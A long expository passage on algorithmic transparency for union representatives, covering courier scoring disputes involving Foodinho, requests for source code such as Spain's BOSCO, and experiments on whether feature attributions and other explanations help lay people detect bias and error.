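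Weights can be misleading because a factor's influence also depends on how much its values vary. In the courier score, customer rating has a weight of 0.20 and deliveries 0.35, so deliveries seem to matter less than twice as much. But suppose almost every courier has a customer rating between 88 and 96, and their delivery scores range from 20 to 90. Ratings can then separate two of these couriers by at most 1.6 points, while deliveries can separate them by up to 24.5, so in practice deliveries largely decide who books first.

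Foodinho's notice similarly did not show how much a single missed booking lowered a courier's score. Scores ran from 0 to 5, so a 5 per cent weight is presumably worth a quarter of a point at most, but a missed booking could have taken away all of that or a small part of it. A union would need to know this, and how close together couriers' scores were, before it could tell members how a day's strike might affect them. One worked example and the current cut-off score would provide most of this information without disclosing the formula.

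### The four harms on paper

A description can expose harm (a), the penalty for strikes and illness, if it defines its terms. For this harm, the definition matters more than the weight. Almost any union official would notice the problem on reading "Attendance falls whenever a courier misses a booked shift, whatever the reason". They would not notice it from "Attendance: 10 per cent" alone, though that might prompt someone to ask what attendance means.

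A reader can suspect harm (b), the proxy for caring duties, from the words "high-demand hours", as the Palermo unions did. A reader cannot tell from the description how many couriers with caring duties miss the top third, or whether they would miss it anyway because they make fewer deliveries. The Palermo judge did not require this information, but it could be decisive if an employer had a good business justification, because a court would then have to weigh the firm's need against the size of the disadvantage.

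The description contains no sign of harms (c) and (d). The formula is correct, and the firm may have described it honestly, but the managers who wrote the description may not know about the location fault or the defect with names.

An accuracy figure would not help much. Foodinho's July 2023 notice put the accuracy of its information at 99.9 per cent, and the Turin judge called this an assertion to be taken on trust, because the unions could not check it. The figure could also be true of a firm with harm (c). If 99.9 per cent of 50,000 shift records are right, 50 are wrong. If all 50 are false absences recorded against the same 12 couriers, each courier has about four on average.

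### False and outdated descriptions

Everything so far assumes that the description is true. Foodinho's notice also said that the score did not take possible grounds of discrimination into account, even indirectly. The Turin judge rejected this claim using only the criteria listed in the same notice, because a rule that treats strikers and disabled people like anyone else who misses a slot can discriminate indirectly. A representative can do the same, and should trust a company's assessment of its own system much less than its list of rules.

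Comparing documents can also reveal omissions, and it takes patience but no technical training. According to the notice, a courier who declined an order would simply receive the next one available. The judge compared this with a warning on the company's website that frequently declining orders could reduce couriers' earnings and slow the growth of their score. The notice had left out the wait for the next order.

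Some discrepancies are harder to interpret. The Turin order reports that the notice gave limits of 10 to 20 failed attempts at facial recognition, depending on the city. Four months later, the Palermo court treated limits of 6 and 8 as undisputed. Foodinho may have lowered the limits in the meantime, or the notice may have been wrong from the start.

Rules like these change. In a later courier's case, Tribunale di Torino's *Trib.Torino 4 aprile 2025 n. 598* (2025), the deadline for giving up a booked slot had moved from three hours before the start to ten minutes. The parties were also still arguing about something as basic as whether the score influenced the assignment of orders as well as the booking of slots.

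The December 2025 judgment gave the unions the right to the weights of the score that Foodinho had used to determine couriers' shifts. By then, Foodinho had abandoned the system, which the unions had asked about three years earlier. NIdiL CGIL describes a new model in which couriers log in freely, without slots or a ranking, but an algorithm still decides who gets which order.

The company's past descriptions may now be impossible to check. In January 2026, Glovo's general manager for Italy told a Milan court that the company had deleted all its data on couriers' shifts, on its privacy officer's instructions. Four couriers were claiming unpaid wages going back to 2019. LaPresse (2026) reports that the deletions began in May 2025 and that the company could not produce the documents on shifts and incentives that the judge had requested. A union that receives a description would do well to date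 it, keep it and ask the company to preserve the records needed to check it.

Inspectors can test a description in ways that a union cannot. When Italy's data protection authority investigated Foodinho in 2022 and 2023, it had officers search databases (Garante Privacy, 2024). Unions had only the company's documents and their members' experience. Italian law does not entitle them to a meeting about what they receive because, as Maraga points out, it imposes a duty to inform but not to consult.

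### When there is no short list of weights

Foodinho's score had four factors. A trained model may have thousands of inputs, and the effect of each can depend on the others. Suppose a model raises a courier's score by 10 points for evening work if they ride a motorbike, and lowers it by 10 points if they cycle. In a firm with equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero, so a table of average effects would suggest that evening work does not matter, even though it changes the score of every courier who does it. The Palermo court's demand to know how factors interact is reasonable for a score with four factors, but it may be impossible for anyone to explain the interactions in a large model in words.

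A list of inputs can still be useful to a union. Uber Eats, for example, refers to the likelihood that a courier will accept an order. A parent who turns down late orders may look unlikely to accept, and so may a striker who checks in and refuses every order, which is how Foodinho said its couriers should strike. If the app then offers these people less work, it penalises them for refusing. Uber Eats's wording does not prove that this happens, but a union can use it to decide which members to ask and what records to request.

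Long lists also have drawbacks. Irrelevant detail increased people's trust in the bar-exam model that Correll, Havens and Nourani built, but that detail concerned individual predictions, so the result may not apply to a list of inputs. Still, an official who receives 2,000 variable names in alphabetical order is unlikely to notice the three that matter. A company could help by grouping inputs by what they measure and stating where each group comes from.

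Developers often publish a model card, a short document that describes a trained model's purpose, training data and performance, sometimes with separate results for different groups. There is little evidence on how lay people read such documents, but when Verheyden and colleagues tested the job-matching dashboard, most participants could pick out the worst-off group from results shown by group, which gives some reason for hope. If a model card contains such results, a representative can look for a disparity without knowing anything about the inputs, but would have to take the company's figures on trust, as with Foodinho's 99.9 per cent.

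An account of the training data is harder to use, because the reader has to work out how an omission would affect the model. If the invented firm trained a model only on records of couriers who had stayed for at least a year, it might have left out many parents who quit because they could not get suitable shifts. An official who knows why people leave could notice this, but would still need the model's results to find out whether the omission had distorted it.

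The Turin judge identified a gap of this kind in Foodinho's notice. It did not describe the make-up of the database behind the facial recognition system or any measures against discrimination, although the risk of discrimination had already emerged in commercial systems such as those of IBM and Microsoft. With failure rates for couriers of different skin colours, the unions would have known whether they had a stronger claim than the one about cities.

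## What does source code reveal to people who cannot read it?

A union that doubts its employer's description of a system may ask for the source code, because the program's instructions must contain any rule the computer applies, including one that a manager left out of a notice. But somebody has to read the code, and much of what determines a courier's score lies outside it.

### What the code contains and leaves out

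Part of the invented courier firm's program might look like this in Python, a common programming language:

```
for shift in booked_shifts:
    if not shift.present:
        attendance = attendance - settings.penalty

key = name.encode("ascii", "ignore").decode().strip()
if key == "":
    return 0
```

CCOO's guide for union representatives compares algorithms to recipes, and the first three lines read a little like one. For each shift a courier booked, if the courier was not present, the program lowers attendance by a penalty. Those lines don't check for a strike or an illness, which confirms harm (a). A patient official might work this out, but people easily overlook a missing check.

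The last three lines cause harm (d), though few officials would guess that they do. They remove every character of a courier's name that is not in the basic English alphabet. "José" becomes "Jos", which is harmless here, but a name written in Arabic or Cyrillic script disappears entirely, and the program gives the courier a score of 0. An experienced programmer would probably stop to check these lines, because mistakes in handling names are common.

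The other two harms are not visible in the code. For harm (c), the program takes the value of "shift.present" from the location system and treats it as correct. The code would be the same whether the location data for 12 couriers were right or wrong. For harm (b), a reader would see that the formula uses high-demand hours, which a written description would also show, but would find nothing about who has children.

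The code also doesn't include the size of the penalty. That is in a settings file, which a manager can edit without changing the program, and the list of busy hours may be there too. The code doesn't record what staff do either. A dispatcher may correct false absences by hand every Monday, or may never check for them.

If the system uses a trained model, a union would also need the file of learned numbers, because the source code may be a few lines that load this file and apply it to a courier's data.

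### The argument of "Accountable Algorithms"

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), the best-known case against relying on source code, argues that disclosing the code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a process is fair.

Disclosing source code is insufficient partly because non-experts cannot read it, even experts struggle to predict what a program will do, and the code of a trained model does not contain the rule the model has learned. Even someone who understood the code would have no guarantee that the organisation used that program, unaltered, to decide a particular case. To check, an outsider would need the input data and the full environment the program ran in, including the other software on the machine.

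They think disclosure is often unnecessary because an organisation can prove things about a rule while keeping it secret. The organisation first runs the rule through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, but a different rule would produce a different string, so the organisation would be caught if it changed the rule later. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a given decision came from the rule it committed to, without revealing the rule or anyone's data.

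These tools establish what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the organisation announced a set of rules and applied them consistently. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that applying rules consistently does not make them good. The courier firm, for example, could prove that it deducts points from every striker in the same way. A works council would also find the proof no easier to check than the code. The tools work best when engineers build them in from the start, so they are little help to a union dealing with a program that already exists.

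The argument is therefore stronger against treating code as a complete answer than against using it as one piece of evidence. Kroll (2018) also argues, in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. Transparency efforts have nonetheless shifted away from disclosing the code and data of AI tools, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*.

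### BOSCO and the Spanish electricity subsidy

Spain discounts the electricity bills of vulnerable households by 35 per cent, or 50 per cent for the worst off. A household applies to its electricity company, which enters the details in a government program called BOSCO. The program checks official databases and returns a green or red flag, and the company must follow that result. A refused applicant gets no specific reasons.

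In September 2018 Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, asked the responsible ministry for the program's technical specification, test results and source code. The ministry did not reply. In February 2019 the national transparency council ordered it to release everything except the code, which the council considered protected by intellectual property. The ministry then handed over two documents, one explaining what the program does and how, and the other listing the situations an applicant might be in and how the program would respond to each.

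Civio announced later that year that BOSCO was wrongly refusing people, according to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. The eventual judgment of Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025) records two errors that Civio reported. The program denied the discount to widows, and it demanded a form of consent from large families that the regulations did not require. Civio did not have the code, so it most likely found the errors in the two documents. A patient reader who knew the regulations could do this without any programming, by checking the listed situations for answers that did not match the regulations.

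Civio went to court for the code to find out whether there were more errors, and lost twice. In December 2021 a judge held that the two documents already showed how the program worked and that it worked correctly. The judge added that when BOSCO lacked the data to reach a result, officials asked the applicant for papers instead of refusing the discount. The judge also said that a decision was lawful if it complied with the regulations, whatever the software did, and that people could appeal. In April 2024 the Audiencia Nacional, a national appeal court, agreed. It held that intellectual property was enough to justify withholding the code and that releasing it would also create serious security risks.

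The government's lawyers argued that applicants who think they qualify should appeal by proving that they meet the conditions, without having to prove that a program malfunctioned. This is a fair answer for a widow who knows the regulations and has her papers in order, but it is much less help to people who see a red flag and assume they don't qualify.

The Tribunal Supremo ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025. It found that the lack of stated reasons made errors hard to detect and that automation multiplied those errors. It noted that Spain had no independent authority to check such programs. The Court held that an explanation of how BOSCO works was not enough, because only the code would let someone verify in detail that the program followed the regulations.

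The known errors apparently came to light through documents, but documents and code expose different mistakes. If officials misunderstood the regulations and wrote the misunderstanding into the specification, a lay reader can find it there. But reading a correct specification won't reveal that a programmer departed from it. At the courier firm, harm (a) is a mistake of the first type and harm (d) of the second.

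BOSCO is also close to the best case for disclosing source code, because its programmers translated published regulations into instructions, and a reader can compare the two line by line. There is no such official text to compare with a courier firm's score. Even BOSCO's complete code would not reveal that a tax record was out of date.

### What specialists found in other programs

In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica asked a US federal court to unseal the code of a DNA analysis program used in thousands of criminal cases, and the judge agreed within about a month. NYU ITP's *A case for clarity in the age of algorithmic injustice* argues that the release itself meant nothing to the public, who learned its implications from a 60-page review by Nathaniel Adams, a master's student in computer science. Adams had examined the program for a defendant and found that it sometimes dropped part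 of the genetic data from its calculation without making this clear to users. Jurors could not have found this in the code, and the lab's own account of its method would not have led anyone to look for it.

In Houston, even an expert could not reproduce the scores that the school district used to decide which teachers to dismiss. The scores came from a private company, SAS, and estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results. SAS withheld its software as a trade secret, even from the district. The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, sued. A federal court's opinion of May 2017 records that the district did not check the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own. The union's expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the underlying code than any teacher.

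The court explained that a teacher could not verify her score from her own file alone. The system calculated scores in relation to one another, so an error in one teacher's score could change everyone else's, and she would need the data behind all of them. The expert's failure did not show that any score was wrong, but the union did not have to show that, because it was arguing that the district could not fairly take away someone's job based on a score that nobody outside SAS could check.

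The court allowed that claim to go to trial and dismissed the others. It said the proper remedy for such a policy would be to overturn it and leave the trade secrets alone. The district settled in October 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The union protected its members without finding a fault in the program, and the public never saw the code.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, got further with code alone. France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, scores households by the risk that it is overpaying them, and sends inspectors to those with high scores. The group obtained the code of two versions of the scoring model that the agency had used between 2010 and 2018, and published its analysis in November 2023. The trained model was simple, and the code included its few dozen weights, so the group's programmers could calculate scores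 for invented households and see what raised the scores.

They found that a household scored higher if it had a low income, was out of work, received the minimum income benefit or lived in a poor neighbourhood. Disabled people who combined work with a disability benefit also scored higher. A lay reader could have learned most of this from a plain list of the inputs with a plus or minus sign beside each. The programming skill went into producing such a list and checking how much each item counted.

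The meaning of the findings is more disputed. The agency says the score is meant to detect payment errors, and that these are more common when a benefit depends on income that changes from month to month. If so, a higher score for poor households may be accurate and still subject them to far more intrusive checks than others. The code cannot settle whether that is justified, and it does not contain the results of the checks. In October 2024, 15 organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring, arguing that it discriminated and used personal data disproportionately. They knew the weights only from versions that the agency had already retired.

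| Program | Who examined it | Main finding | Could a lay person have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSCO | Civio, without the code | Wrong treatment of widows and large families | Yes, by comparing the documents with the regulations |
| DNA analysis | A computer science student | The program dropped data from its calculation | No |
| Houston teacher scores | The union's expert, with partial access | Nobody outside the company could reproduce a score | No, though a lay person could ask who had checked them |
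| French benefits score | A digital rights group's programmers | Poverty and insecure work raised the score | Mostly, from a list of inputs and weights |

### Security, gaming and trade secrets

The Spanish government opposed disclosure largely on security grounds. Its technical experts warned that an attacker with BOSCO's code could look for "zero-day" flaws, which are weaknesses the owner does not know about and so has not fixed. The attacker might use them to reach linked databases that record people's incomes, their disabilities, and whether they have suffered gender-based violence. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre added that disclosing any program's code makes its vulnerabilities more serious.

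The Tribunal Supremo accepted that disclosure carried a security risk, but objected that the government's argument applied to any software. If a risk common to all software were enough to justify secrecy, nobody could ever obtain source code, and the transparency law contains no such absolute exception. The court added that the code held no personal data, that outside scrutiny could strengthen security by exposing flaws early, and that the government had published the code of its own Covid contact-tracing app. The ruling shows that a general warning is not enough to justify secrecy, but not that the risk is small. A government that identified a specific weakness might have a stronger case.

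One objection to disclosure is that people who know a rule will game it. Kroll and colleagues give the example of tax audits, which lose much of their value if cheats can work out which returns the authorities will pick. The CNAF used a similar argument to withhold its current model. The strength of the objection depends on the inputs. A fraudster might learn to avoid a suspicious pattern of declarations, but poor families cannot easily earn more or move to a richer district to game a score. Couriers would game an attendance score mostly by turning up, which the firm says it wants.

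The Court thought the usual reasons for protecting intellectual property were weak for a program that the state had written to carry out its public duties and did not sell. It suggested that officials could limit misuse by making the recipient sign a confidentiality agreement or by banning other uses of the code.

CCOO's lawyers want to extend the judgment to employers. Gualda (2026), in *Transparencia algorítmica y control democrático del poder tecnológico en la empresa*, accepts that the Spanish works council right does not mention source code. But Gualda argues that if a company's documents are not enough to reconstruct how the system decides or assess whether it is fair, the company should give representatives the code or a functional equivalent. Representatives might inspect it in a controlled setting, under their duty of confidentiality.

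The proposal is sensible, but the judgment gives it only partial support. The Court applied a public information law to a state-owned program, whereas a delivery company competes in a market and would have more reason to claim secrecy. Since C-203/22, however, the company could not expect an automatic exemption when a worker relies on data protection law. The Palermo court ordered Foodinho to disclose far more about its score, but still accepted that source code could stay secret. For a score with four inputs, the "functional equivalent" would probably be more useful to a works council anyway, provided it includes the settings and someone has checked it against the code.

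### Language models as readers

All these cases began before an official could paste a program into a chatbot and ask what it does. Language models now explain code in plain language within seconds, and they can find faults that the programmers missed. In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems that used such models to find and repair security flaws. Together, the seven finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. Models have improved considerably since then.

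Non-experts can now ask a language model about code, which weakens the claim that code is illegible to them. An official who gave a current model the courier program and asked which couriers it might treat differently would very likely be told about both the missing exception for strikes and the line that deletes non-Latin names. Finding that line would previously have taken a programmer. A model could also compare BOSCO's code with the regulations and list the differences for a lawyer to check.

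The contest is still an imperfect guide to what representatives would achieve. Specialist teams built the systems, and a security flaw is easy to confirm because a system can supply an input that triggers it. Harm (d) is also easy to confirm, since anyone can run the program with an Arabic name and see the score of 0. Harm (b) is harder. A model may flag high-demand hours as a possible disadvantage to parents, but it may also flag customer ratings, attendance and half a dozen other things. Some of these warnings would be false alarms, and an official with no data on couriers would have little basis for telling which.

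Fluent answers, like the model-written explanations in the experiment described earlier, may also make officials more confident without making them better at detecting faults. The direct test would be to give officials programs with and without planted harms and count what they report with a model's help. Without such results, it is reasonable to expect that officials would find more of the faults visible in the code, but there is little basis for estimating how many false alarms they would also raise.

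A model cannot make up for missing material. Without the program's settings, it cannot determine the penalty, and its answer may be a guess that is not marked as one. The conditions of access may also rule out using a model. A council that has promised confidentiality could break that promise by uploading the code to an outside service, so it would need to agree in advance on a model that runs on the firm's computers or the council's. If the firm controls the model, the council should choose the questions and keep the full answers.

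An official can check some of a model's claims without reading any code. If one claim is that the program gives 0 to anyone with a name in a non-Latin script, the official can ask the two couriers with such names for their scores.

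## Do explanations of a model's decisions help lay people notice bias and error?

An explanation is much shorter than a program, and it concerns a person the representative may know. Since the ruling in C-203/22, a courier who is disadvantaged by a fully automated decision can demand an explanation and take it to a union. Many explanations list the inputs, with a number showing how much each raised or lowered the result. Since 2018, researchers have tested these and other kinds of explanation on several thousand people. The results are mostly discouraging for using explanations to find discrimination, though a few show what would help.

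### How software divides a score among its inputs

The usual technique is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the gap between one person's result and the average result. For a formula that only adds up weighted inputs, like the courier score, anyone can calculate the shares:

Contribution = weight × (the courier's value − the average value)

Suppose the couriers at the invented firm average 60 for high-demand hours, and one of them has 40. The weight is 0.35, so high-demand hours contribute 0.35 × (40 − 60) = −7 points. Her full explanation might look like this:

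| Input | Her value | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 70 | 60 | 0.35 | +3.5 |
| High-demand hours | 40 | 60 | 0.35 | −7.0 |
| Customer rating | 90 | 92 | 0.20 | −0.4 |
| Attendance | 100 | 95 | 0.10 | +0.5 |

The contributions add up to −3.4, which is the difference between her score of 66.5 and the average of 69.9.

An explanation that includes "High-demand hours: −7" would look the same for a parent and for someone who just prefers mornings. A single explanation therefore hides harm (b), the loss to carers as a group, even when every number is right.

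Because contributions measure distance from the average, they also hide anything that affects everyone equally. If all 400 couriers went on strike and each lost 20 points for attendance, the average would fall by 20 and no explanation would show any loss. This would not change who books first, but in a system with a fixed minimum, like the rating that Uber Eats required, the lost points could shut couriers out without their explanations showing why.

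If the firm's software works out contributions from the weights, an official with a calculator would see a sign of harm (d). The two couriers with names in non-Latin scripts would each get four ordinary-looking contributions that don't add up to their score of 0.

Trained models need a more elaborate method, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. Many tools, including a popular one called SHAP, use Shapley values, which come from the mathematics of sharing a joint payoff among several players. The software starts from the average prediction, reveals the person's inputs one at a time and records how far the prediction moves at each step. The order can affect the result, so the software tries every order, or a large sample of them, and averages the movements for each input. For a simple weighted sum, the order makes no difference, and the answer is again the weight times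 the input's distance from its average.

The model described earlier adds 10 points for evening work if a courier rides a motorbike and subtracts 10 if the courier cycles. Suppose half the couriers cycle, and half of each group work evenings. A cyclist who works evenings loses 10 points. If the software reveals evening work first, the prediction does not change, because the gains and losses cancel out, and the bicycle then takes off all 10 points. If it reveals the bicycle first, the prediction drops by 5, and evening work takes off the other 5. Averaging the two orders gives −2.5 for evening work and −7.5 for the bicycle. Both figures are correct by the method's definition, but a courier who read "evening work: −2.5" could not tell from it that giving up evenings would restore all 10 points.

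### Bias through gender and bias through a proxy

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations like the courier's help people notice discrimination. They recruited 369 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept the answers of the 350 who failed at most one attention check. Participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. In each batch of ten applicants, the model favoured three of the five men and two of the five women.

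Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's college, which was a proxy for gender because the list included women's colleges. About three-fifths of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how much each input had counted for or against the applicant.

A chart with a bar for gender made people more likely to recognise that the model was unfair, while a chart with a bar for college instead made no significant difference to what they noticed. People with either chart accepted fewer women than people without one, so the gender chart made participants both more aware of the bias and more inclined to follow it.

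Participants' written comments suggest how this happened. Without a chart, people relied on their own impressions of a college, and one had never heard of Kenyon. With a chart, they adopted the model's assessment, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Their predictions also became more accurate, presumably because the researchers had built the difference between men and women into the data. An employer could truthfully cite such an improvement to defend a biased system.

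After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had approved too few women compared with men. They also told some of the people in the college version which colleges women mostly attended. These are the results for people who received both pieces of information, alongside the effect of the chart alone:

| What participants in the college version had | Compared with | Recognised unfairness | Approval rates of men and women |
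|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | Nothing | No significant change | Further apart |
| Facts about the bias and the colleges | Nothing | More | No significant change |
| Chart and facts | Chart alone | More | Closer together |
| Chart and facts | Nothing | More | No significant change |

Without a chart, telling people about the bias alone had no significant effect in either version. Adding the facts to the chart made decisions fairer, but only about as fair as they had been without the chart. Some people weren't swayed by any of this information, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

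Whether representatives recognise bias matters more than what they would decide, because they do not approve loans. The facts helped participants a good deal in recognising it. A union that knows a score disadvantages women, and that evening hours are a proxy for caring duties, will probably see the connection in an explanation. But someone has to measure the disadvantage first, and that measurement already gives the union most of what it needs. The experiment also included no fair model, so we don't know how many people would have called one unfair after hearing the same warning.

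In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 non-experts to grant or refuse parole in three conditions: alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a graphic showing how biased the AI was between ethnic groups. The researchers used the same criminal records for Black and white, male and female candidates, so the records gave no reason to treat any group differently. With the graphic, decisions were significantly less biased by ethnicity and sex than when people decided alone, but only marginally fairer than with the recommendations without the graphic.

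The recommendations in this experiment were balanced, and a random number generator produced the bias figures. The result therefore suggests that a warning makes people more careful about their own decisions. It does not show that they can find bias themselves, because the bias figures were already displayed in the graphic.

### Mistakes in plain view

People can look for errors without first agreeing on a standard of fairness, which they need when looking for bias. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice a model's errors in four experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some could see the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the flat had, so it set far too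 high a price for a flat the researchers had invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

People who could see the weights of a model with two inputs were better at predicting what it would do. But people who could see the weights, whether the model had two inputs or eight, corrected the bathroom mistake less than people who could not. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices and got the same result.

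The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd flat. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before seeing the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than participants who had seen the weights in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants read a note pointing out the flat's unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared.

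A works council could easily use both remedies. Before opening the explanations, members could write down the scores they expect for a few couriers they know, and they could ask the firm to identify its most unusual cases. Keeping the material short would also help. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,000 people, who became less accurate at working out a model's output as the number of operations grew, even with models that researchers usually consider easy to interpret.

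The most favourable result comes from Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. They asked 199 people online to study a graduate admissions algorithm that used 15 facts about each applicant to reach one of four decisions, from strong reject to strong accept. Some participants saw a bar chart of how the facts added up to the decision. Some could change the facts and see whether the decision changed, a form of counterfactual access discussed in the next section. Others had both features, and the rest could only browse a fixed set of applicants.

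Both features improved scores on a quiz about how the algorithm worked. Changing the facts helped more but took longer. The bar chart improved scores without making people feel that they understood more, so it did not create an illusion of understanding here. Neither feature affected how much people trusted the algorithm.

This is good evidence that lay people can learn how a system works from a well-designed explanation. But the quiz had no questions about whether the algorithm treated anyone badly. In the New York experiments, the people who could best predict the two-input model were among those who missed the model's mistake on the three-bathroom flat, which is a reason not to assume that people who understand a model will catch its mistakes.

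### Faults that nobody has pointed out

A model can learn to rely on a spurious signal, a clue that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data but is otherwise unrelated to that answer. A model that reads X-rays, for example, may rely on the tag that one hospital puts on its images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people to judge models that identify dog breeds, some of which relied on spurious signals. About half the participants had trained a model before, so as a group they knew more about models than most representatives would.

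The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants then saw one of three kinds of explanation, or none, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
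| Map of the parts of the image that mattered | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Test of how much a chosen concept mattered | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images that mattered most | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept test rejected the faulty model. In that test, someone names a concept, such as a pattern of stripes, and the software measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on it. People who saw influential training images gave every model, good or bad, a lukewarm 3. Maps of the image lowered ratings of the faulty model, but only to the middle of the scale.

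The maps can also cause false alarms. In separate technical tests, Adebayo and colleagues found that maps often highlighted a hospital tag even when the model was ignoring it. A more hopeful paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may effectively detect unknown signals, and proposes a way to score explanation software on this ability. A high score would mean that the explanation contains a usable clue, but people would still have to notice it.

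These were image models, and a list of courier inputs is easier to read than a coloured map. But people in the loan experiment also found the bias that worked through colleges only after somebody had told them about it. Representatives have one advantage, because their members bring them suspicions. If several parents complain that they never get good shifts, the union already has a concept to test.

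### Accurate explanations that mislead

A company can hide what its model relies on behind an explanation that matches the model's decisions almost perfectly. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. They wrote three sets of simple rules to explain it. Each set agreed with the model in at least 97 per cent of cases, but only one mentioned race and gender.

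Forty-one law students, all with some familiarity with bail decisions, saw either the model or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it. Nine per cent of those who saw the model itself said yes, as did 10 per cent of those who saw the explanation that mentioned race and gender. The figure rose to 70 per cent when the explanation left out race and gender, and to 88 per cent when it also included facts the students considered relevant, such as earlier failures to appear in court. Each group had only about ten people, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

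The trick works because other facts about a person can stand in for the ones an explanation omits. Suppose the courier firm secretly recorded who had children and put parents at the bottom of the list. If parents were the only couriers with fewer than 30 points for high-demand hours, the firm could explain that couriers with fewer than 30 points book last. This rule would predict every booking correctly but conceal why parents booked last. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even if it agrees with the model in every case.

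Although the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, most relied on looking for forbidden words. Six other students could ask the software for different explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that representatives should insist on asking their own questions.

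### Choosing what a summary leaves out

An honest summary can also fail to reveal misconduct, because it has to leave things out. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study this problem with a formal model. A lender builds a complex function that predicts from an applicant's details how likely that person is to repay. A regulator wants good predictions too, but also wants smaller differences between ethnic groups. The function is too complex for the regulator to examine, so it sees only an approximation, a weighted sum of a few inputs.

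In the simplest version of Blattner and colleagues' model, the lender uses the weights the regulator dictates for the inputs the regulator can see, and sets the other weights as it likes. They illustrate this with a manager who scores job applicants on whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their CVs. If the company sees only how the score depends on degrees, the manager can still penalise gaps, which will disadvantage women if women have more of them.

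Everything then depends on which inputs the summary includes. Standard explanation tools try to lose as little information as possible, which means choosing the inputs that make this quantity smallest:

Average of (f(x) − weighted sum of the chosen inputs)²

For a regulator worried about group differences, Blattner and colleagues show that it is better to choose the inputs that minimise this instead:

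Average of (g − weighted sum of the chosen inputs)²

Here g is 1 for members of the majority group and 0 for everyone else. The regulator should look at the inputs that best predict group membership, even if other inputs explain more of the score.

Suppose that at the courier firm, deliveries have a standard deviation of 20 points across couriers and high-demand hours have one of 15. If the inputs vary independently and the other two hardly vary, deliveries account for about 64 per cent of the variation in scores and high-demand hours for about 36 per cent. A summary with room for one input would name deliveries. That would be the best one-line description of the score, but it would omit high-demand hours, the only input that has much to do with caring duties. A union looking for harm to carers should ask which input best separates carers from everyone else, and then how much weight it has.

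Blattner and colleagues tested both kinds of summary on about 300,000 US credit files with more than 500 variables. Without regulation, the lender's approval rate would be 4.5 percentage points higher for majority applicants than for minority applicants. A regulator with the standard summary cut the gap to 0.9 points, and one with the targeted summary cut it almost to zero. Forcing the lender to use a very simple, fully transparent model reduced the gap by only 1 point and made its predictions considerably worse.

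The standard summary therefore provided most of the benefit in this case, and the targeted one provided the rest. The result is also evidence against requiring every model to be simple enough to read. In the formal model, that requirement is better only if the conflict between lender and regulator is harder to describe than the function the regulator would ideally want.

Representatives are in a weaker position than this regulator because they cannot dictate weights and may not know what to worry about. Choosing the right inputs also requires data on group membership. Blattner and colleagues had to estimate ethnicity from names and addresses, and a courier firm may have no record of who has children. But a union can ask for an explanation that addresses the harm it suspects, and it should be wary of accepting whichever inputs the software ranks highest.

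### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning step by step before answering. If the courier firm used one to decide appeals against lost shifts, it could give each courier a page of reasoning in ordinary language, and a works council might well prefer that to a list of numbers.

People find fluent reasoning hard to check, especially when they like the conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read reasoning with deliberate flaws. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and people who agreed and trusted more detected fewer errors. They seldom noticed missing steps, perhaps because readers supply a missing premise without realising it. An official who already thinks a courier is unreliable could easily fail to notice that the model's explanation never mentions her sick note.

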